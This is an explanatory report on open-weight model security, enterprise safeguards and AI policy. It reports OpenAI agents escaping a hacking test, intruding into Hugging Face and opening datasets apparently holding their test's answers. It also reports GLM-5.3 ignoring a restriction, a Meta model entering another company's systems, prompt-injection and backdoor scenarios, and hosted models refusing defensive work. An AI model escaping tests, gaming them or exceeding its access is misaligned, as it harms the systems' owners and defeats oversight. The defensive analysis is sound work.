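Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that the company can also weaken its own model's protections by fine-tuning, merging or compressing it, even if the model still performs as well on ordinary tasks. A good result for the original GLM-5.2 therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a compressed copy.

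### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

Microsoft and NVIDIA gave that warning in joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced on 16 October. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types. At the booking company, the five categories might include problems like these:

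| Category | Possible problem at the booking company |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A hostile bug report gets the agent to run an attacker's command |
| Data protection | The agent copies patients' details from a database into a public bug report |
| Content | The model writes offensive text that ends up in a message to patients |
| Human and AI interaction | A programmer trusts a confident answer and doesn't check the code |
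| Bias | The model writes booking rules that put some groups of patients at a disadvantage |

According to the guidance, "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk", because the model's use and the safeguards around it also matter. NVIDIA makes much the same argument in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which lists permissions, logs and evaluation among what security depends on. NVIDIA publishes open-weight models and sells the chips that run them, so it benefits if companies accept this view. But the guidance also acknowledges that nobody can enforce a provider's safeguards on every copy of a model.

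Retraining a model takes time, so a new kind of attack may spread before the corrected weights are ready. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to keep several layers of protection that they can change quickly, including filters, access restrictions, request limits and human oversight. The two companies plan further papers on the systems and applications around a model. Those papers will be important for coding agents, which can do damage only through the tools and files they can reach.

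### What the company should do, in order

The company should start with measures that limit damage whatever the cause, such as restricting what the agent can reach. An agent might run a harmful command because an attacker has hijacked it, because the weights contain a backdoor, or because the model ignores a restriction, as GLM-5.3 did in one of Irregular's tests.

| Step | What the company does | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
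|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited permissions | Gives the agent one project at a time and no passwords for live systems, and has a person approve risky actions | Theft or deletion of anything outside the project | The agent can damage the project itself |
| 2. Isolation | Runs commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that is easy to rebuild, and puts the server behind a login on the internal network | Harm to the programmer's computer, and use of the server by strangers | A flaw in the sandbox may let an attacker out |
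| 3. Outbound network limits | Lets the sandbox contact only a short list of addresses | Sending stolen data out or fetching an attacker's instructions | Data can leave through an address on the list |
| 4. Separate filters | Checks outside text before the model reads it and commands before they run | Known and clumsy attacks | New attacks get through, and harmless text sets off alarms |
| 5. Logging | Records requests, commands and connections | Attacks that would otherwise go on unnoticed | The first theft may be over before anyone looks |
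| 6. Updates | Installs fixes for the serving program, gateway and agent program | Attacks through flaws that have a fix | Flaws that nobody has reported yet |
| 7. Tests after every change | Repeats the same safety and coding tests | Putting a weakened model or faulty setting into use | Attacks that the tests don't include |

Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint recommends a sandbox for running code with open-weight models, according to IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*. He also worries that companies are rushing to adopt these models without properly inspecting what they install. Taking the first three steps before giving all 60 programmers access would help, since those steps don't depend on the company having found every problem.

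Limits on outbound connections are particularly useful against backdoors. If the sandbox had been able to contact only the company's own servers, ProjectDiscovery's backdoor could not have fetched its instructions or sent out passwords, even though it would still have been in the weights.

False alarms limit the usefulness of filters, although a company can add one without changing how its programmers work. Suppose the agent reads 10,000 pieces of outside text a day and one of them is hostile. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text would raise about 100 false alarms a day for roughly one real attack, and programmers would soon learn to ignore it. The company could do better by checking only text from strangers, such as public bug reports, or by looking for dangerous commands instead of suspicious words.

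A rough calculation shows why the company should combine these steps with a model that resists hijacking well:

successful attacks a year = hostile texts × chance the model follows one × chance the other controls fail

If the agent receives 50 hostile texts a year and its model follows 17% of them, as Nemotron seems to, it would obey an attacker eight or nine times a year. If other controls stop 95% of those attacks, one would succeed about every two years. With a model as resistant as Gemini 4 Argon, one would succeed about every 13 years even without other controls. Only the 17% and Gemini's resistance come from tests, and real attackers may be better or worse than Gray Swan's. Still, the company should compare open-weight models on resistance to hijacking as well as price and coding skill.

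The organisation also needs to protect its logs, which will contain source code and perhaps patients' details. A carelessly handled log could leak the data that the organisation brought in-house to protect. If an agent is hijacked, good logs let the organisation find out which passwords it read and replace those passwords. Somebody has to check the logs regularly, because the provider no longer does.

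The company should quickly install fixes for software such as LiteLLM or vLLM, since attackers may already be using the flaws. A new version of the model can usually wait until the company has tested it. Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend watching for newly reported vulnerabilities and for changes to the sites that distribute the model.

The company can start its tests with Model Risk Bench, which NVIDIA released on 1 December 2026. The tools use the same set of risks as the October guidance and are available on GitHub, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses those risks in its safety index and tests legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. The booking company should also test both, because a model that refuses to discuss passwords can't help fix a login page.

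It should also add hostile bug reports of its own and run them many times. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the company can be about 95% confident that the true success rate for that kind of attack is below:

3 ÷ n

If 30 hijack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 10%, and even after 300 failures it could be as high as 1%. At a 1% rate, an organisation whose model reads 50 hostile texts a year would have one hijack every two years on average.

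## Do open weights help defenders as much as attackers?

In July 2026 Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in, because the closed models it tried first refused much of the work. The intruders were OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. This is probably the clearest case so far of open weights helping a defender.

### The attack on Hugging Face

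The agents got in through a malicious dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's servers automatically process uploaded datasets, and this one made a server run the agents' commands. The agents then collected passwords and keys and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed them with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

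The agents opened no customer content except five datasets, which seemed to hold solutions to the test they were taking. Hugging Face found no changes to the models and datasets it hosts for the public, and its own published software was clean. The agents could have done much more harm. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the Italian consultancy noze, they had gained permission to change the company's source code, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes there either. noze pointed out that no independent forensic team had confirmed these findings. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check what its models had done.

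### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to read a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruders had done. This required sending real attack commands and exploit code to the model, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face as saying the safeguards "couldn't determine that we were trying to defend versus attacking". An investigator who wants to know what a malicious command does has to submit the same command that an attacker would submit to have it improved.

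Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers. The model deciphered most of the material the agents had encrypted. It also helped the team list the passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. The log contained working credentials, which never left the company's systems.

One case can show that this problem exists, but not how common it is. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, from the AI newsletter The Batch, mentions that its writer's team had a similar experience. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has powerful hardware, expert staff, and a business that depends on open models. Jernite credited GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the attack quickly, but the company's written account describes using the model only for the analysis.

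No one compared GLM-5.2 with a closed model whose safeguards the provider had relaxed for an approved defender. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to such a model after the attack. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

### Small teams, private data and research

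Small teams may gain more from open weights than Hugging Face did, because they are less likely to get into a restricted programme. Axios reported that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". The company argues that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

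Some defensive work needs less hardware than the size of these models suggests. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, but a program called colibri can run it with about 25 gigabytes of memory by fetching parts from disk as it needs them, according to noze. This makes the model much slower. A volunteer could leave it reviewing code overnight, but it would be little use for reading thousands of log entries during an attack.

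Confidentiality also matters before an attack. A hospital that searches its own software for flaws produces a list of ways to break into its systems. A self-hosted model lets the hospital keep that list on its own machines until it has fixed the flaws.

Security companies can also train an open-weight model further for their own work. In 2025 the network company Cisco trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on security text and published the result as Foundation-Sec-8B. Cisco reported that in its own tests the model matched the 70-billion-weight Llama on some security tasks. A model that small can sort security alerts all day on modest hardware.

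Safety researchers often need the weights themselves. Microsoft's backdoor scanner and the TamperBench tests of safeguards depend on them. However, the TamperBench team and Inria's backdoor researchers worked mostly with small models, so much of this research would be possible even if nobody published the most powerful ones. Some research does require a particular model's weights. Anthropic needed GLM-5.3's to find out how cheaply someone could remove its refusals.

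### Z.ai's 2,436 vulnerabilities

Z.ai's strongest evidence that its models help defenders is a public ledger of vulnerabilities (*披露账本*). The ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects when GLM-5.3 launched on 14 August 2026. The company rated 107 of them critical, 990 high, 1,286 medium and 53 low.

Only 53 of the flaws, about 2%, were public, so outsiders couldn't check the other 2,383. The public ones included flaws in Linux, Apple's Safari browser and the FreeBSD operating system, with numbers from CVE, the international catalogue of vulnerabilities. These catalogue numbers are some evidence that people outside Z.ai accepted the flaws as real. The ledger's summary didn't include the number of flaws fixed, which would better measure how much safer the software had become.

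The models' contribution is also hard to measure. noze found that one company, Clouditera Security, submitted 1,364 of the flaws, or 56%. Laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted 325 and 212, and the security firm NSFOCUS submitted 205. These organisations have their own experts and tools, and the totals don't show what they would have found without GLM.

Z.ai and its partners had found all these flaws two weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. They may have used earlier GLM models, whose weights were public. But any flaws they found with GLM-5.3 are evidence for giving selected defenders early access, which a company can do without ever publishing the weights.

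### Does public inspection make a model safer?

Supporters of open-source software have long argued that public code is safer because more people can find its mistakes. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." This benefit depends on several steps after publication, and some of them are much harder with weights than with code.

| What has to happen | Open-source program | Open-weight model |
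|---|---|---|
| Somebody examines it | Common for popular programs, rare for obscure ones | Common for famous models, rare for the thousands of derivatives |
| They recognise a flaw | They can read the faulty lines | They can see bad behaviour but usually can't find its cause in the weights |
| Somebody repairs it | A programmer changes the lines and tests the result | The developer retrains the model, which may change other behaviour |
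| The repair reaches users | Many programs update themselves | Each user has to replace the file, and an attacker won't |

People may not look for flaws even in ordinary code. Z.ai says the flaws in its ledger had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years, and that the oldest dated from 1981. That average seems high, since many popular projects are younger. But Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, was there for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014, even though anyone could have read the code.

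Language models make it much easier to inspect code because they can read what no volunteer has time for. This strengthens the old argument for open-source software, but attackers can use the same models to read the same code. Keeping code secret doesn't reliably stop attackers. OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face showed that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code.

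Public inspection of weights is most useful as a form of product testing. Irregular could report that GLM-5.3 ignored an instruction not to reproduce memorized code, and Anthropic could publish an unflattering study of a competitor's model. Neither needed Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai couldn't stop them by closing their accounts. Companies can use such findings to avoid choosing a bad model.

Publishing a warning about a flaw in an open-weight model doesn't repair the copies people already have, and it can help attackers. If researchers publish a sentence that reliably hijacks agents built on a popular open-weight model, careful companies will add a filter or change models, but everyone else will be easier to attack. With a closed model, the researchers could wait to publish until the developer had protected all its users.

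### Why finding flaws is only the start for defenders

A better model helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. After finding a flaw, an attacker has to build an exploit and reach a target. A defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and get everyone to install it, and these steps still depend heavily on people.

Anthropic's published figures show that its Claude models find possible vulnerabilities faster than people review and fix them. By 2 November 2026, the models had found 37,966 in open-source software over the previous year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review. Maintainers had fixed 629, about one in eight of those reported.

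The share of fixes is low partly because many reports were recent, and some of the unreviewed ones may be false alarms. Still, Anthropic says that human review is the main limit on how fast it can report flaws, and that a published fix may not be widely installed. Claude is a closed model, but 50 good reports would take a project just as much work to fix if they came from an open-weight model.

The CyberGym paper introduced a test of whether models can trigger known flaws. The researchers also searched for new flaws, and noze points out that this search produced 759 crashes but only nine confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities, or about 84 crashes to check for each one. Anthropic's 94% suggests that newer systems waste much less of reviewers' time, but somebody still has to check the results. This work burdens maintainers more than attackers, because an attacker can stop at the first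 flaw that works, while a maintainer can't safely ignore the rest.

Wider access also lets more people send bad security reports. cURL, a volunteer-run tool that many programs use to transfer data, stopped paying for security reports and temporarily stopped taking them through the reporting site HackerOne, according to *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (Help Net Security, 2026). Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, hoped that ending the payments would discourage worthless AI-written submissions. Unlike Microsoft and Google, cURL can't easily hire more people to read reports.

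Defenders who send proposed fixes with their reports take some of this work off the maintainers. The security company Trail of Bits runs a project that does this for some of the flaws it reports. Its *Issues found* lists 2,036 reports on 70 codebases. A third of the reports had a proposed fix. Maintainers had accepted 466 of these fixes, and the other 213 were pending. The accepted fixes cover 23% of all reports, nearly twice Anthropic's share, but the two projects cover different software and periods, so sending fixes may not explain the whole difference.

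### When wider access favours each side

A small calculation shows why fixing most flaws may not be enough. Suppose defenders have fixed a share f of the flaws in a program, and an attacker finds k flaws at random:

chance that at least one still works = 1 − fᵏ

If defenders have fixed 90% and the attacker finds ten, the chance is 65%. If they have fixed 99%, it falls to about 10%.

Defenders do better when an attack needs several flaws at once. If defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws and an attack needs two of them, the chance that both still work is 1%. This is why repairing one shared flaw in Firefox disrupted several of the attacks GLM-5.3 had built.

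The formula also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Defenders who search first and fix what they find can leave attackers far fewer to exploit, so a head start helps more than the formula suggests. If both sides get the model on the same day, an attacker may have a working exploit before the maintainer has finished reading the bug report.

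| Situation | Wider access tends to favour defenders when | It tends to favour attackers when |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Defenders had a similar model months earlier | Both sides get the ability at once |
| Repairs | Maintainers have the staff to write and test fixes | Reports arrive faster than volunteers can handle them |
| Installation | Updates install themselves quickly | Old machines stay in use for years |
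| Type of attack | It needs several unfixed flaws | One flaw is enough |
| Access to closed models | Defenders can't get the best ones | Defenders already have them and attackers don't |

The same release can therefore help one organisation and endanger another. A browser company that ships weekly updates can fix the bugs described in many good reports fairly quickly. The owner of an abandoned web server gets no fixes, while attackers get a better tool for finding such servers. Many machines still lacked even the widely publicised PHP fix a week after its release.

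Defenders also know more about their own systems, and noze argues that this favours them because a defender's agent can use a list of the organisation's servers, software versions and earlier checks. It points to CyberGym, where one model's success rate rose from 3.45% to 17.12% with more information. This is weak support, because the extra information described the flaw itself and, at the highest level of detail, included the fix. An attacker can get much the same information from a published security patch.

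### Vetted access to closed models

A developer can instead keep its strongest model closed and let approved defenders use it. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, for which it promised up to $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI has Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its Daybreak programme.

Restricted access gives approved defenders a stronger model than the one attackers can download. CNA reported that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 were about equal at confirming known flaws, with GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5% on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scoring 83.8%. But in six hours Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-development tasks, while GLM-5.3 completed 130. Defenders develop attacks to show that a flaw is dangerous and needs fixing first. The provider can also keep records and remove an approved user who turns out to be a criminal.

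Restricting access to a model leaves out some defenders, because somebody has to choose who gets it. In April the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source software for running internet services, told its projects that they could ask AI companies for access but that some would not get it. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) advised maintainers to start with whatever model was available, because the foundation had succeeded with widely sold commercial models. So a project without access to the best model can still find flaws, but it may miss some that a better-equipped attacker would find.

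Approval can also come too late. Hugging Face is one of the best-known companies in AI, yet it joined OpenAI's programme only after OpenAI's agents had broken in. A smaller company attacked outside working hours would probably wait longer. Providers could reduce this problem by approving hospitals, security firms and software maintainers in advance, or by reviewing emergency requests quickly.

Approved users also have to send their data to the provider, and some can't share passwords or patient records. They can lose access through no fault of their own. When the US government restricted foreign nationals' use of some of Anthropic's models, the company switched those models off for everyone.

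An organisation can combine the two approaches by using a vetted closed model to look for flaws before an attack and keeping an open-weight model ready for data that must stay inside the organisation or that a hosted model will not process. The open-weight model may not need to be especially capable at attacks. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation, even though it had completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios.

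## Can law and policy govern weights that anyone can copy?

Laws can delay new open-weight models, make published ones harder to find or rent, and punish people who commit crimes with them. They can't bring back copies that people have already downloaded. A government can act at five points:

| Where a rule applies | What it can reach | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before release | New models from companies that the government can fine or refuse a licence | A developer in another country publishes a similar model |
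| The hosting site | The public pages where most people find models | File sharing, foreign sites and renamed copies |
| The cloud or inference provider, which runs models for customers | Models too large for users' own computers | Private hardware, smaller models and providers abroad |
| The user | Known businesses, public bodies, and criminals whom the police can find | Hidden identities and missing records |
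| The systems that might be attacked | Software makers and organisations, whichever model an attacker uses | Attackers look for machines that nobody has updated |

### Meta's licence and China's army

A developer can set conditions in its licence, the contract that people accept when they download the weights. Meta's terms for Llama barred military use and espionage. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Some of the researchers worked for the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The team had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogues to help with intelligence work and operational decisions.

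Meta said the researchers had no permission to do this, but it had few ways to stop them. It could end their licence and tell them to delete the model, though it couldn't check whether they had. It could sue in California, whose courts handle disputes under the licence, but it would have struggled to collect anything from an army institute in Beijing. Courts also haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights. If the researchers had uploaded ChatBIT to an American website, Meta could have asked the site to remove it, but the researchers would still have had their own copy.

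The case doesn't show that the army gained much. A research paper doesn't prove that soldiers used the tool, and Alibaba had by then published stronger models that the researchers could have used. Meta called the role of one outdated Llama model irrelevant, given how much China was spending on AI. Days after the Reuters report, Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Until then, the ban had mainly restrained American contractors willing to obey it.

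Licences work better against a business with an address, assets and customers than against a criminal, who can download the same file and ignore the terms. The US company Anysphere built the main model in its coding product, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. If a company like Anysphere broke a licence, the developer could sue or threaten to, and the company's customers would hear about it.

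### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules for open-weight models. Article 53 gives the developer of a general-purpose model four main duties: keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two.

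To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission interpreted these conditions strictly in its July 2025 guidelines. For example, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires large users to negotiate a separate agreement. Llama's licence doesn't qualify. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 might not either, because it requires large companies that host the model to submit to a security review, even though the review is meant to improve safety.

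The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or multiplication). The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer a model in the EU.

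Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens in the training data

GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion weights for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If we assume Z.ai trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the first stage of training took about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU threshold, but later training also counts and might have pushed the total over it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users, but someone first has to notice that the model is dangerous.

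Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission used this power on GLM-5.3, Z.ai could withdraw the model by deleting its download pages and closing its service to Europeans, but it could only ask people to delete copies they had already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues argue more broadly that current rules aren't equipped for models that nobody can recall.

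The power to fine a company is most useful before release, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to test a model while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

### How US policy changed

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and prepare to act if the risks grew.

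The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that it excluded published weights. A company could therefore need a licence to send its private weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them worldwide. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department said the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

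President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further in favour of openness. It said open models had "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. It left developers to choose between open and closed release.

The US government has since intervened more forcefully with closed models than with open ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The department treated access to a hosted model as an export. The order led Anthropic to switch the models off for every customer.

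A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Officials could order a company to stop hosting GLM-5.3, but they couldn't shut down the copies that people run themselves.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that the administration also set up a voluntary safety review for powerful models but apparently left out open-weight ones. He blames this partly on a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group for smaller technology companies. He agrees with the campaigners that a general ban on open-weight models would be a mistake, but sees no reason to exempt these models from testing. His example is Meta, which planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after the closed version 1.1 had entered another company's systems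 during a test. Publishing the new version's weights wouldn't make that behaviour less likely.

Any American rule requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that lawmakers should build speech protections into any licensing system anyway. A partial precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. A federal appeals court found that this violated a mathematician's right to publish his source code, but later withdrew the opinion. Source code is easier to defend as speech than a file of numbers that nobody can interpret, because programmers can read code and use it to explain ideas to one another.

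### Washington's measures against Chinese models

In July 2026 American officials accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, meaning that it had trained its own models on the answers of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (quoted in Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). American companies need a licence to supply US technology to organisations on the Entity List. By mid-October the government hadn't added any Chinese developer to the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

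Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, and it later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Listing a company can make it harder for it to buy American chips, but doesn't stop it from publishing a model or Americans from downloading that model.

Congress has concentrated on who uses Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that in September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. The committees' Republican chairmen compared Chinese models with Huawei equipment. American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen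 admitted that a model would be harder to find than the equipment, because it can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

The chairmen also pointed to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Separately, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

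These cases are a better reason to worry about attackers than to stop American companies from using DeepSeek. Such a ban wouldn't have protected the South Korean banks. DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so an attacker who used one didn't necessarily need the published weights.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. A developer would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that met any one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

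- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations. The largest Chinese models had used about a fifth of that, so by 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to meet this test.
- The model has at least 2 trillion weights. Four Chinese models did by then, including Kimi K3.
- The model is at a "global leading" level, meaning in the world's top ten on a recognised measure. This could cover general performance, a specialised skill or even the amount of use.

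GLM-5.3 probably took too little computing to meet the first test, and it has too few weights to meet the second. The third test is broad enough that a future model with the same hacking skill might need a licence. Separate items in the draft on cyber tools would prohibit exporting some AI systems that generate malware able to attack critical infrastructure, and require a licence for some that find software flaws, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

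The proposal has large exceptions. It doesn't cover technology already public through an open-source release (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, 2026). Hosted services would also stay outside it (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says the ministry also plans automatic licences for open-source releases. If developers can get those licences easily, the rules may hardly slow publication. ChinaTalk points out that companies also have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

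The export restrictions were still a proposal in early December, but since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The ministry's form includes questions about exports without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases. Registration lets the government see what companies plan to export, and officials could use that information to write stricter rules.

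The Chinese government's reasons for the export controls don't closely match foreign worries. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, cites analysts who say the controls protect national security and stop core technology from leaving the country. An official applying those aims might approve a model that would help criminals attack foreign hospitals, or refuse a harmless one with a valuable design. The columnist Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, writes that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply but "is making clear that it can".

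### Hosting sites

Hugging Face is an American company, so a US law could require it to take models down. MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail a safety test and enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. He says a ban isn't pointless just because criminals will break it, since governments also ban guns and pirated films even though some people still get them.

He overstates his case when he says attackers would have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run the model with a large cloud company. The first Llama spread through file sharing without either. Chinese users can also download many of the same models from ModelScope, a site run by Alibaba. But a ban would stop some people. Anyone can now find thousands of altered models with a simple search, and an amateur might give up if the search returned nothing or only suspicious files from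 strangers.

A hosting site can use hashes to block exact copies of a model, but not compressed or fine-tuned versions. It would often have to trust what uploaders say about where those versions came from.

A site could also remove only the versions altered to stop refusing requests. This would inconvenience some security researchers but leave the original available to businesses. It would do less to limit attacks, because the unaltered GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 accepted many offensive cyber tasks. In general, neither US nor EU law makes an altered language model illegal in itself, so hosting sites mostly set their own rules.

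### Cloud companies and chips

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many attackers will rent it. An inference provider can check its customers' identity, keep records and filter requests. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should focus more on these providers and abandon export controls that don't work.

Hosting providers don't seem to use their ability to stop misuse much. None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI's Firefox experiment refused a request or intervened. A law could require them to look for misuse, but strict filters would also block defenders, as Hugging Face found with closed models.

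A company that only rents out chips sees less. The customer loads the model and sends the requests, possibly in encrypted form. The company can check who is paying and how many chips they use, but a criminal's use of eight chips to run GLM-5.3 may look much like a bank's.

Governments can also use cloud companies to slow foreign developers. The US rule from November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, The Vanguard USA reported.

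That limit on chips can delay the next powerful model, but it does almost nothing about the misuse of existing ones. If each chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips would need about two years for the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the largest Chinese models. A developer that wants to release several models a year needs many more. But Anthropic used only 2,200 GPU hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, which the same 750 chips could do in about three hours, and an attacker can run the resulting model on eight chips.

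### Users

A government can tell its own agencies and suppliers which models they can use. The Department of Homeland Security has excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian systems, according to Yeni Şafak. The House chairmen want to exclude all Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants.

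Such rules could protect the organisations they cover from a backdoor or insecure code, but enforcing them requires accurate records. An agency might buy a customer service program without knowing that it runs on a version of Qwen that the supplier fine-tuned and renamed. The rules would also exclude models based on origin rather than measured security, even though CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than the other open-weight models it tested.

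Criminal law applies to people who misuse a model. Breaking into a computer without permission is already a crime in most countries, whatever software the intruder used. In July 2026 a British court sentenced two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider to five and a half years in prison each for an attack on London's transport authority. Uren thinks police are finally bringing such groups under control. Investigators can't get a provider's records when the model is self-hosted, but intruders still leave traces on the networks they attack and have to collect their money. State hackers and criminals in countries that won't extradite them have less to fear.

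### The systems that might be attacked

In June 2026 Uren called stopping bad actors from getting dangerous models "an unwinnable battle". He expects that everyone will be able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and wants governments to focus on improving the security of public and private systems.

This is the only one of the five points where a rule also helps against copies already in circulation. Attackers can't exploit a flaw that has been fixed, whether they use a stolen Claude, a downloaded GLM or no AI at all. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU to fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. It largely exempts volunteers who write open-source software, so it won't provide staff for the projects that already receive more vulnerability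 reports than they can handle.

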